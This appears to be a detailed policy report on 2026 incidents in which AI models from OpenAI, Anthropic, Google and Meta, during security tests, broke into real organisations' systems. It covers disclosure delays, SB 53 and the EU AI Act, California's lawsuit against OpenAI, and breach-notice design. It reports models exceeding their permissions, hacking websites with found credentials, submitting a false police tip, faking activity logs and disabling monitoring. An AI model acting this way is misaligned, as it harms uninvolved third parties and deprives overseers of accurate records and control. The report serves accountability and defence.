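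Google had felt that the cases did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google said that the companies had suffered no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misaligned. "We ensured the three entities were made aware," Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The statement does not specify whether Google or Irregular notified the companies, although Sabin reported that Adkins's team had contacted them. Google did not say when the companies were notified.

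If Google warned the victims promptly and nothing was damaged, the general public had little to act on, so Google's silence is easier to defend than silence about a breached repository. But outsiders had to take both conditions on trust. Anthropic's July account had also sounded reassuring, and it became considerably worse after six weeks of further work.

### Irregular's account

Irregular was the only organisation that had dealt with all of these developers, so it could have published a full list. In August it published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which explains how the fictional company's name came to match a real website. Irregular had checked the name but missed the site, which was not widely known. Models from several developers then attacked that site. The developers' counts of victims may therefore overlap, and outsiders cannot work out the total.

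The post gives no total either, and no dates for the break-ins. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's argument that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had one cause. The break-ins were still separate for the victims, who each have their own passwords to change. Woodward also thought that Irregular's statement that it had found no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems" could mislead. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, not the companies that their models attacked.

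The Record reported that the post did not say whether anyone had notified the victims. The published text does say that Irregular "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but not who notified them or when. Either the reporter missed that sentence or Irregular added it later.

Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done so by then. Irregular later told Sabin that it had notified all relevant developers in late July and that the Gemini cases came from the same security issues. Google was therefore a relevant customer too, and it did not comment publicly for at least three more weeks. Readers of the August post could easily have concluded that no other developer was involved. A contractor has reason to let its customers comment first, but it should not suggest that they all have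 before that is true.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, and indicated it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic published its own report on 9 October.

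Anthropic said it had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page asking the public for information about a murder, sending a tip is an obvious task. In its 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic called the overall impact of this and similar cases minimal and said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

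The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The tip probably took up little of their time because they had marked it as spam, but Anthropic could not have relied on that. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they might have spent weeks on it or questioned an innocent person, and a warning in October would have come too late to prevent either.

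Anyone can fill in the form, so the model did not exploit a vulnerability or break into anything. The police needed a short message identifying the false tip, and a CVE record or a list of indicators would have been useless to them.

The police also spoke publicly before Anthropic published its report. Anthropic disclosed in that report that a model had submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before that step. Anthropic did not name the site, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The public therefore knows much more about the case in which the recipient complained.

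### How long each developer took

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests and operated the site with credentials it found. The incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, and Irregular had told OpenAI about it six days before the report. OpenAI did not name the website or the model.

| Developer and case | When it happened | Developer learned of it | Victim told | Public statement |
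|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July; it already knew of the break-in | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | No date given | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | Two by 30 July; the third later | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Meta | No date given | Late July, according to Irregular | No date given | 5 August, after a press report |
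| Google | May | End of July | By 18 September | 18 September, after a press report |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact its first three victims after finding the cases. No other developer's dates show how long it took to contact victims who did not already know. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face sooner, but its task was much easier because Hugging Face was already investigating.

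The public learned of the cases between one day (Hugging Face) and about seven weeks (Google) after the developer did. Developers often took much longer than that to learn of a case themselves. Google's cases went unnoticed for at least two months, and Anthropic's fourth case for about seven months.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, responded much faster in a test of its own. The test began on 25 July and deliberately gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic internet access. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. According to OpenAI, the institute found 19 events in which models had gone beyond what they were allowed to do. The institute informed OpenAI on 3 August and published a report the next day that named the models and gave the detection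 times. A spokesperson told The Record that it had also notified the affected people and platforms.

### Should an old case run on the same clock as a live one?

A developer that searches its old logs finds intrusions that ended months ago. Nobody has to expel an intruder or close a way in, so there is a case for allowing more time before disclosure. The work can also be enormous. Anthropic's second search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which it had to review with Claude's help.

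A strict deadline could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, since a company that never searches has nothing to report and attracts no criticism. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, argued that these disclosures were possible because a developer had audited its own history and called the victims, and that nothing guaranteed others would do the same. Haste can also cause errors. Anthropic blamed those in its July analysis partly on its wish to disclose quickly.

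The age of the case makes little difference to the victim. A password stolen in April still works in July unless someone has changed it, and a criminal may since have found the same weakness. Delay can even do more harm in an old case, because many companies delete their logs after a few months and the victim may lose the evidence it needs to check the developer's account. Unlike Hugging Face in July, the developer knows who the attacker was, and its transcripts usually show which systems the model entered and what it took.

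Developers therefore have a good case for taking more time over the public explanation, but a weak one for delaying the first call to the victim. That call needs to include only the name of the affected system, the dates and a list of what the model took or changed, so the developer can make it before understanding why the model acted as it did. Anthropic did this in July, three days after finding the cases and six weeks before it had a settled account of the models' behaviour.

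A serious drawback of starting the reporting deadline when the developer finds a case is that it favours companies that rarely check. The Philadelphia police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting, and such a deadline would have addressed only the slow reporting. If developers also publish the date of the original event, readers can judge the two delays separately. Meta's statement of 5 August gave neither the date of the break-in nor the date Meta discovered it.

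## Which reporting duties applied by December 2026

The developers set most of these timetables themselves because few laws specified when or to whom they had to report. California officials concluded that the state's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 intrusion. EU law probably required a report to a regulator, but not to Hugging Face's users.

California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act are aimed at companies that develop the most powerful models. Broader laws can also apply to a break-in, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its NIS2 directive on network security and US rules on what listed companies must tell investors. Whether one of these broader laws applies depends on facts such as whether the stolen files contained personal data, not on whether an AI model was involved.

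| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as death, injury or catastrophic harm | A "serious incident", such as death, or serious harm to health or property |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | "Without undue delay" |
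| Recipient | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement if the danger is imminent | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Does the public see the report? | No, the public records law does not cover it | Article 55 does not require it |
| Position in July 2026 | In force since 1 January | In force, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it |

### California's exception for tests

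State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

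The harm in July was far below the level lawmakers had in mind. Nobody died or was injured, whereas an analysis by the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A second obstacle, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, is that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

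Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests to correct it before release. If every case counted as an incident, the state would receive a great many reports of events safely contained in a sandbox, and companies might test less. But Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test. Developers also switch off safeguards during tests, so a broad exception covers some of the riskiest moments in a model's development. An exception limited to events that stay inside the test environment would protect honest testing just as well.

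The scope of the current exception is also debatable. Mission Local reports that developers must disclose dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model if it happens outside an evaluation, and that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Because OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, someone could argue that the exception should cover only the behaviour under test. The state's conclusion fits a broader reading, in which the exception covers any behaviour during an evaluation, but it may rest only on the lack of serious harm.

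A 15-day reporting deadline would not necessarily have made OpenAI disclose the incident sooner. OpenAI connected its models with the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public announcement. Counting from an earlier discovery would have made more difference. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory, so a report on that takeover would have been due on 20 July. The agents had already left Hugging Face by then, but JFrog's other customers did not learn which product had the flaws until a week later.

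The public would not have seen the report in any case, because California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. Large developers must publish only a general framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. That framework may help people choose between developers, but it doesn't identify which files they should check.

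SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty fits the July attack more closely, because an internal research prototype carried out most of it. The office may have received a summary that covered the prototype, but these summaries are confidential too.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. An office that receives no reports can't easily tell whether there were no serious incidents or companies failed to report them.

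Under the text published by the California Legislature, the state's emergency office may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, even if they do not require a report to California. The state could then receive fewer reports, but companies would not have to report the same incident twice. For now, this provision has little practical effect on AI developers because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law.

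Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July intrusion because it would have given the state several ways to act. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which California could have begun setting up before the intrusion. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

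### Was it a "serious incident" under EU law?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, before SB 53 became law.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason to hesitate before reporting, although a court or another authority could still reach its own conclusions about the same facts.

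It is hard to decide which incidents are serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition and notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The definition covers incidents that lead, "directly or indirectly", to one of several kinds of harm, and the July intrusion does not fit neatly under any of them.

The clearest kind is death or serious harm to someone's health, and nobody has reported either. Another is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Many companies depend on the Hugging Face Hub, but it is uncertain whether a model repository counts as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had also rebuilt the affected machines by 16 July, so the disruption is hard to call irreversible.

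The Act also covers breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which include data protection. This provision could apply if the private data the agents copied included personal information. That is less likely because the datasets Hugging Face described appeared to concern cybersecurity tests.

The remaining question is whether there was serious harm to property. The agents took private test files, which lose much of their value once the answers leak. But the owners still have their files, and lawyers could argue over whether copied data is damaged property. The cost of rebuilding several clusters may be a stronger argument for calling the harm serious.

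Despite these difficulties, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable. The article also says that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for these models, but warns that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. One difficulty is deciding which model to consider. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to customers, though the agents in the test used a version with fewer safeguards. The research prototype used for most of the attack was never intended for release. If the Act covers only models that a company offers to others, OpenAI could argue that it does not cover the prototype, the more dangerous of the two. That would be odd, because agents running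 on both models took part in the same attack.

A second OpenAI case shows how much discretion the vague reporting threshold leaves to the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a more recently discovered incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, adding that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv presented the missing report as a failure to follow the rules, but noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

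An informal conversation may give the AI Office the same facts as a formal report, but it is a weaker basis for enforcement because officials cannot easily show later what the company told them, when it told them, or what it left out.

### Hugging Face, OpenAI and JFrog

Hugging Face was the victim in July, and neither AI law requires victims to report. Any legal duty to tell its users would have come from the broader laws on personal data and network security. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens, which is more than a law limited to personal data would require.

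On California's reading of SB 53, OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion, but it probably had one under the AI Act. Neither law's reporting duties had changed by December, though the AI Office had gained the power to enforce the European duty in August. If the same intrusion happened now, OpenAI would face greater consequences for a late or incomplete report to the AI Office, but neither law would require it to tell the public, as before.

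JFrog does not develop frontier models, so neither SB 53 nor Article 55 covered the Artifactory flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products, is more relevant, but its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities was due to start in September 2026, too late for the fixes JFrog released in July. Artifactory is clearly a product, because customers install it on their own machines. It is less clear whether a hosted repository such as the Hub is one, and the CVE programme had much the same argument about hosted services.

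The meaning of "exploited" could also be disputed, since the agents attacked Artifactory on OpenAI's own servers during a test. A reporting duty does little if the vendor can decide that an attack on one customer's test system does not count.

### What governments did about the July intrusion

Legislators and prosecutors responded mainly by asking OpenAI for information. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reported that members of a US Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mission Local wrote that members of Congress demanded key records from the company "to little avail".

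Attorney General Sunday of Pennsylvania joined a coalition that demanded more transparency from OpenAI. In its announcement, his office said that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI says it used the model only internally. The mistake matters because customers could use a released model, and the remedy would be different.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI was calling for a stronger SB 53 on 25 August, the day before it published its technical report. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. A wider reporting duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI would no longer be at a disadvantage for disclosing more than they do.

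On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting proposals appeared two months later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law, and the list does not mention warning the users of an affected platform.

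Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check whether the developer had reported every incident. The emergency office cannot check this from the reports alone.

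The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, says that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Those disclosures included OpenAI's 38-page report, which contained far more than most companies publish after a breach.

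### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the strongest official action. He opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The subpoena followed a series of incidents with the company's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

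Bonta based the complaint on public nuisance law and a state unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and does not rely on a duty to report incidents. Under this theory, a company can be liable for silence that makes its other statements misleading, even if it broke no reporting rule.

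The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had not made about two-thirds of the incidents public. Some of those may have been minor events inside OpenAI's own network that no outsider needed to act on. The numbers do not show how many involved another company's systems.

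Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, notified affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing further cases. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

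Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the 53 or more unpublished incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total about $265,000, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the orders and the claim on profits are probably the greater threat.

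### Who the reports reach

Suppose a developer downloaded a public model from the Hub on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act would have required anyone to tell the developer which files to check. A report under SB 53 would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps it confidential, and a report under the AI Act would have gone to the EU's AI Office.

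Public disclosure duties, such as data breach laws, mostly protect people whose personal information is exposed. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches, but that no law in force requires AI developers to make incidents like this one public. Someone who downloads a model without an account may have given the platform no personal information, and can still receive a tampered file.

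A confidential report lets a company describe an unfixed flaw to a regulator without alerting attackers, and include guesses it would not put in a public notice. But the regulator then has to warn the people at risk, or make the company do so. An office that collects reports about catastrophic risk may not consider a tampered model its responsibility, especially if the model is small and its users are spread across many countries.

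### Lawyers, police and the written record

Companies also have legal reasons to publish less than they know, including the risk of liability, as the lawsuit against OpenAI shows. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A spokesperson complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

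Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for the incidents it did not publish, so withholding them is legally risky too. What companies decide will depend partly on whether the court counts OpenAI's disclosures in its favour.

Police requests are another reason for delay. Investigators may want to watch an intruder's accounts or collect evidence without alerting the intruder. Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the police, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement, according to KQED. Neither company is known to have withheld details at the request of the police. Once OpenAI had stopped its own agents, there was no intruder left to alert, so such a request would have been hard to justify.

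Contracts often include confidentiality clauses, which can also keep companies quiet. Such clauses may help explain why Irregular waited for its customers to comment before publishing its own account, although it did not give that reason.

In the United States, legal privilege normally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice from the other side in a lawsuit. If the lawyers hire the forensic experts, the company can argue that privilege also covers the experts' findings. In its August report, OpenAI describes its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, as "retained to assist counsel".

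Such an arrangement may lead people to write less down. A lawyer who fears that a court will order a report's release may prefer a short summary, or ask the experts to explain their findings in a meeting. That leaves less written material for the company's engineers to learn from and for regulators to request.

Without this protection, however, a company might investigate less thoroughly. Managers are more likely to ask what went wrong, and staff to admit mistakes, if the answers will not appear in a lawsuit. Confidentiality can also make a company more willing to approach the authorities, because it can get legal advice on the facts before deciding what to report.

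OpenAI's report does not show which effect was stronger. Its technical part is detailed, so lawyers' involvement did not keep those facts from the public. The report contains much less about staff decisions. For example, after the 27 June alert, the people on call advised that the test could continue, but the report does not explain why. OpenAI wrote that it was focusing on technical lessons and separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Legal caution could account for the missing detail, since who knew what is central to a negligence claim. OpenAI may also have thought that the technical lessons would be more useful to other companies.

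Downstream users rarely need the information that lawyers have most reason to protect. Privilege generally covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other, but not underlying facts such as the dates of an intrusion, the names of altered files and the hashes of malicious ones, even if an expert working for a lawyer found them. A company may prefer not to publish these facts, but it cannot fairly say that privilege prevents it.

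## What an incident report should contain for users of a repository

Operators often write about an intrusion in the order they investigated it, covering how the attacker got in, where the attacker went and how staff responded. Users have more practical questions because they have to replace tokens, ship a product and sometimes answer customers of their own who want a reply the same day.

### Five decisions and the facts they need

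| What the user has to decide | Facts the user needs |
|---|---|
| Which credentials to replace | Systems the intruder reached; types of credential taken |
| Whether to stop using a download or return to an older one | Exposure window; whether the intruder could have changed public files; which revisions the operator checked, and how |
| Where to search in one's own logs | Exposure window; indicators of compromise |
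| Whether to patch or reconfigure similar software | An identifier for each flaw, or a reason for having none |
| What to tell one's own customers | Attribution by layer, with confidence; open questions; date of the next update |

The operator should give the exposure window in UTC, because a phrase such as "over a weekend" covers different hours in different places. A July weekend in California ends at 4 p.m. on Monday in Tokyo. The operator should also give two start times: the intruder's earliest known action, and the latest time at which it is confident that nobody had yet got in. If its logs go back only 30 days, it may be unable to give the second time, and it should tell users if so.

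Users also need to know separately what the intruder could read, what they could change and which changes reached the public. Dubach recommends a sentence for each. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its source code, but OpenAI later reported the unmerged change of 13 July. Dubach writes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commit "that shipped", which fits OpenAI's account. Someone who read only noze's summary would have thought the intruder never changed the code.

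As Secure Blink objected, "cloud credentials" is too broad a description of what an intruder took. For example, the agents took temporary credentials for Hugging Face's worker machines and a key to its private network. If a temporary credential expired last week, a partner company only needs to check what the intruder did with it.

A report also needs to label how certain each entry is. Dubach uses four labels: confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. "Assessed" means a named source has interpreted the evidence and explained how. "Corrected" is the least common label in company reports but may be the most useful, because returning readers can immediately see what has changed.

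A good entry for a flaw can be short. On 1 September 2026 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, published a note on a library that many Hugging Face users install. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) gives the number CVE-2026-80047 and the affected versions, 4.49.0 through 5.8.1. It explains that the library saves a stranger's code on the user's machine before asking for consent, but does not run it. A developer can check in a minute whether their version is affected. No comparable entry is known for the flaws in Hugging Face's dataset workers. If there is a reason for that, explaining it would help users of similar software.

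### How people respond to breach notices

Most research on breach notices concerns those sent to consumers whose personal data a company has lost. In *You "Might" Be Affected*, Zou and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices sent to customers. Readability formulas rated 97% of them difficult or fairly difficult. About 70% used words such as "may" or "might" to hedge on whether the recipient was affected, and about 40% assured readers that the company had no evidence of misuse. The study did not test how readers understood the notices.

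*(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) is based on data from 249 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Of these, 63 had accounts on sites that had announced a breach. Only 33% of the 63 changed their password on the breached site, and only 13% did so within three months of the announcement.

Many people never notice a breach announcement. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"* (2021), Mayer, Zou and colleagues showed 413 people up to three breaches each that had exposed their email addresses and other details. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches.

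An experiment with network administrators comes closer to the situation of a repository's users. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) warned the operators of insecure machines, varying who received the message and how much detail it gave. Detailed messages sent directly to the responsible contact worked best, leading an additional 11% of contacts to fix the problem compared with a group that received no message. Most contacts still did nothing, and reminders made no difference.

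These studies support putting the required action in the first lines and the details directly below, although none of them covered AI models, and a developer whose product depends on a download may pay more attention than a shop's customer does. They also support publishing the same facts in machine-readable form, so that a scanner can compare a company's models with a list of bad commits every night, even if nobody opens the email.

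### What "no evidence of tampering" is worth

The value of a search that finds no tampering depends on how much tampering it would have caught. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 break-ins at model repositories, the intruder altered a public model in 50 (5%).

Suppose the operators compare their files with trusted copies, and this search catches 90% of such changes. They find 45 of the 50 cases and miss five. They also find nothing in the 950 cases without such changes. Of the 955 clean results, five (about 0.5%) are wrong.

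Suppose instead that they only look through login records for anything odd, and catch 30% of cases. They find 15 and miss 35. Of 985 clean results, 35 are wrong, or about 3.6%, which is only a little below the original 5%. In both situations the operators can truthfully write that they found no evidence of tampering, but the remaining risk is about seven times as high in the second.

If p is the chance of tampering before the search and s is the share of cases the search would catch, the chance that remains after a clean result is

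p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

The formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm. Users also need to know whether the intruder could change public files, because this affects the starting probability. If the operator has confirmed that the intruder had that permission, 5% may be too low. If the probability starts at 20%, the strong search lowers it to 2.4% and the weak one to 14.9%.

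A second search helps if it can catch what the first one missed. Adding an independent search that catches 90% of cases to one that catches 30% would reduce the risk from 3.6% to about 0.4%. If both searches rely on the same incomplete logs, the second may add almost nothing.

Investigators can easily overestimate how much they would catch. In July, a plain scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken, according to noze. Hugging Face's investigators recovered four times as many after they reproduced the key the agents had used to disguise their traffic. An investigator who stopped after the first scan could have confidently published a badly incomplete list. These figures cover stolen secrets, not altered models, and nobody knows how many secrets the better method missed.

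The method behind "verified clean" also became public with the July timeline. Published packages and container images matched their expected digests, the hashes of the files Hugging Face had meant to release. This comparison catches almost any change to a finished file if the intruder could not also alter the expected digests. It would not catch malicious code added to the source before the company built the package and recorded its digest.

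An operator could tell users much more in three sentences than in the usual phrase, as in this invented example: "We compared all 38,000 commits made to public models between 10 July 09:00 and 13 July 15:00 UTC with our login records. We could not match 12 of them and have contacted the owners. This check would miss a change made with an owner's stolen token." A reader of this notice knows which files the operator checked, for what period, and what kind of tampering might remain.

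### How users can check a revision themselves

Users who have a trusted hash of a file can check for themselves whether it has changed, so they do not need the operator's assurance. Suppose a developer recorded a model's commit hash on 1 July and downloaded that revision again on 12 July. If the developer's computer calculates the same hash from the downloaded files, the files have not changed since 1 July, whatever happened on the repository's servers.

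Checking a large file takes two steps. Git handles files of many gigabytes poorly, so the Hub stores them separately and keeps a small pointer containing each file's SHA-256 hash in the Git history. The developer first confirms that the pointer belongs to the recorded commit, then calculates the hash of the large file and compares it with the one in the pointer. The software has to calculate the hash on the user's machine, because a compromised server could supply altered files in a folder named after the right commit.

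The reference hash has to come from before the intrusion or from somewhere the intruder could not reach. A hash copied from the repository's website after a break-in shows only that the file arrived as the server sent it. Yasmin and colleagues found that only 12% of the projects they examined fixed a model's version, so most would have no older hash to compare unless they had kept the original download. Users of Hugging Face's storage buckets cannot return to an older version.

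A signature adds evidence about who approved the files. The publisher signs with a private key that stays off the platform, and users check the signature with the matching public key. Publishers on the Hub can sign individual commits this way. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so users can detect a changed, missing or extra file.

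In July the agents held 14 Hugging Face users' tokens with write access. With one of these they could have uploaded a file under the owner's name, but they could not have signed it without also stealing the owner's private key. Signing protects only users whose software rejects unsigned files. It does not help if an intruder controls the publisher's computer or if the model was harmful from the start.

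After a break-in, an operator could include in its report a signed list of the file hashes it has checked, and publish copies on a second site. Companies could then automatically check thousands of downloads against the list, including old ones whose names their staff have forgotten.

### What existing templates cover

Several standards already define fields that a repository could use. ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2018, lists what a vulnerability advisory should contain. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a machine-readable format for advisories. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement declares whether a flaw affects a particular product, and vendors can write one in CSAF. OSV, the open database that recorded the LiteLLM attack, has its own format. The table shows which facts have a dedicated field. Authors can put the other facts in free text, where programs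 cannot reliably find them.

| Fact users need | ISO/IEC 29147 | CSAF, including VEX | OSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | No field | No field | No field |
| Systems reached | No field | No field | No field |
| Whether public files could have changed | No field | No field | No field |
| Affected files or revisions | Product and version | Product, version, file hash | Package version or Git commit |
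| Files the operator cleared, and how | No field | "Not affected", with a reason but no search method | No field |
| Types of credential taken | No field | No field | No field |
| Indicators of compromise | No field | No field | Left to each database |
| Identifier for each flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution | No field | No field | No field |
| Open questions | No field | "Under investigation", for each product | No field |
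| Updates | Revision history | Revision history; draft, interim or final status | Date of last change |

CSAF comes closest, and it has a profile for responses to security incidents. But beyond the basic document data, the profile requires only one descriptive note and one link to another source. An operator could satisfy it by pasting in a vague press release.

Existing security advisories show how a report can record updates. In a machine-readable CSAF file for a later JFrog flaw, NCSC-NL records who published the advisory, how to reach the publisher and the exact time of the current version. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives human readers similar information through a serial number, AV26-867, and dated updates on a single page. NVD's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) includes a change history. None of these formats has a field for the date of the next update, which would tell users when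 to check again.

OSV can identify the commits in which a problem begins and ends, which most templates do poorly. Every model on the Hub has a Git history, so an OSV record could in principle list the exact revisions of a tampered model. The package URL, a common naming scheme for software, also has a type for Hugging Face models that uses the commit hash as the version. So the main parts of a machine-readable notice about altered models already exist.

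VEX is poorly suited to reporting break-ins because every VEX statement must refer to a vulnerability. If an intruder used a stolen token, the operator has no vulnerability to cite and so cannot use VEX to declare that a model is safe.

Vulnerabilities in hosted services are also hard to describe because most of these services have no version numbers. After a workshop on GCVE, a decentralised system for numbering vulnerabilities, adulau proposed in *Describing vulnerabilities in online services (SaaS, Cloud, web services)* putting the repair date in the version field. The post also suggested adding a type for services to the usual scheme for naming products, with the service's hostname in place of a vendor. Users of a repository need to know when the danger began as well as when the repair ended it.

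The remaining frameworks are written for other readers. NIST's SP 800-61 revision 3, published in April 2025, is a guide to incident response. It recommends preserving evidence, estimating the size of an incident and informing the people concerned, but it does not specify what a public report should contain, so an operator could follow all of it and still publish a notice without dates.

CISA (2025) released a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities with the agency and its partners. It explains how companies can share voluntarily, which legal protections apply and what CISA does with the information. Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* notes that the playbook encourages partners to share malicious activity and new trends before a crisis. This may help a large company that takes part, but it does not give individual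 users who downloaded a model a list of revisions.

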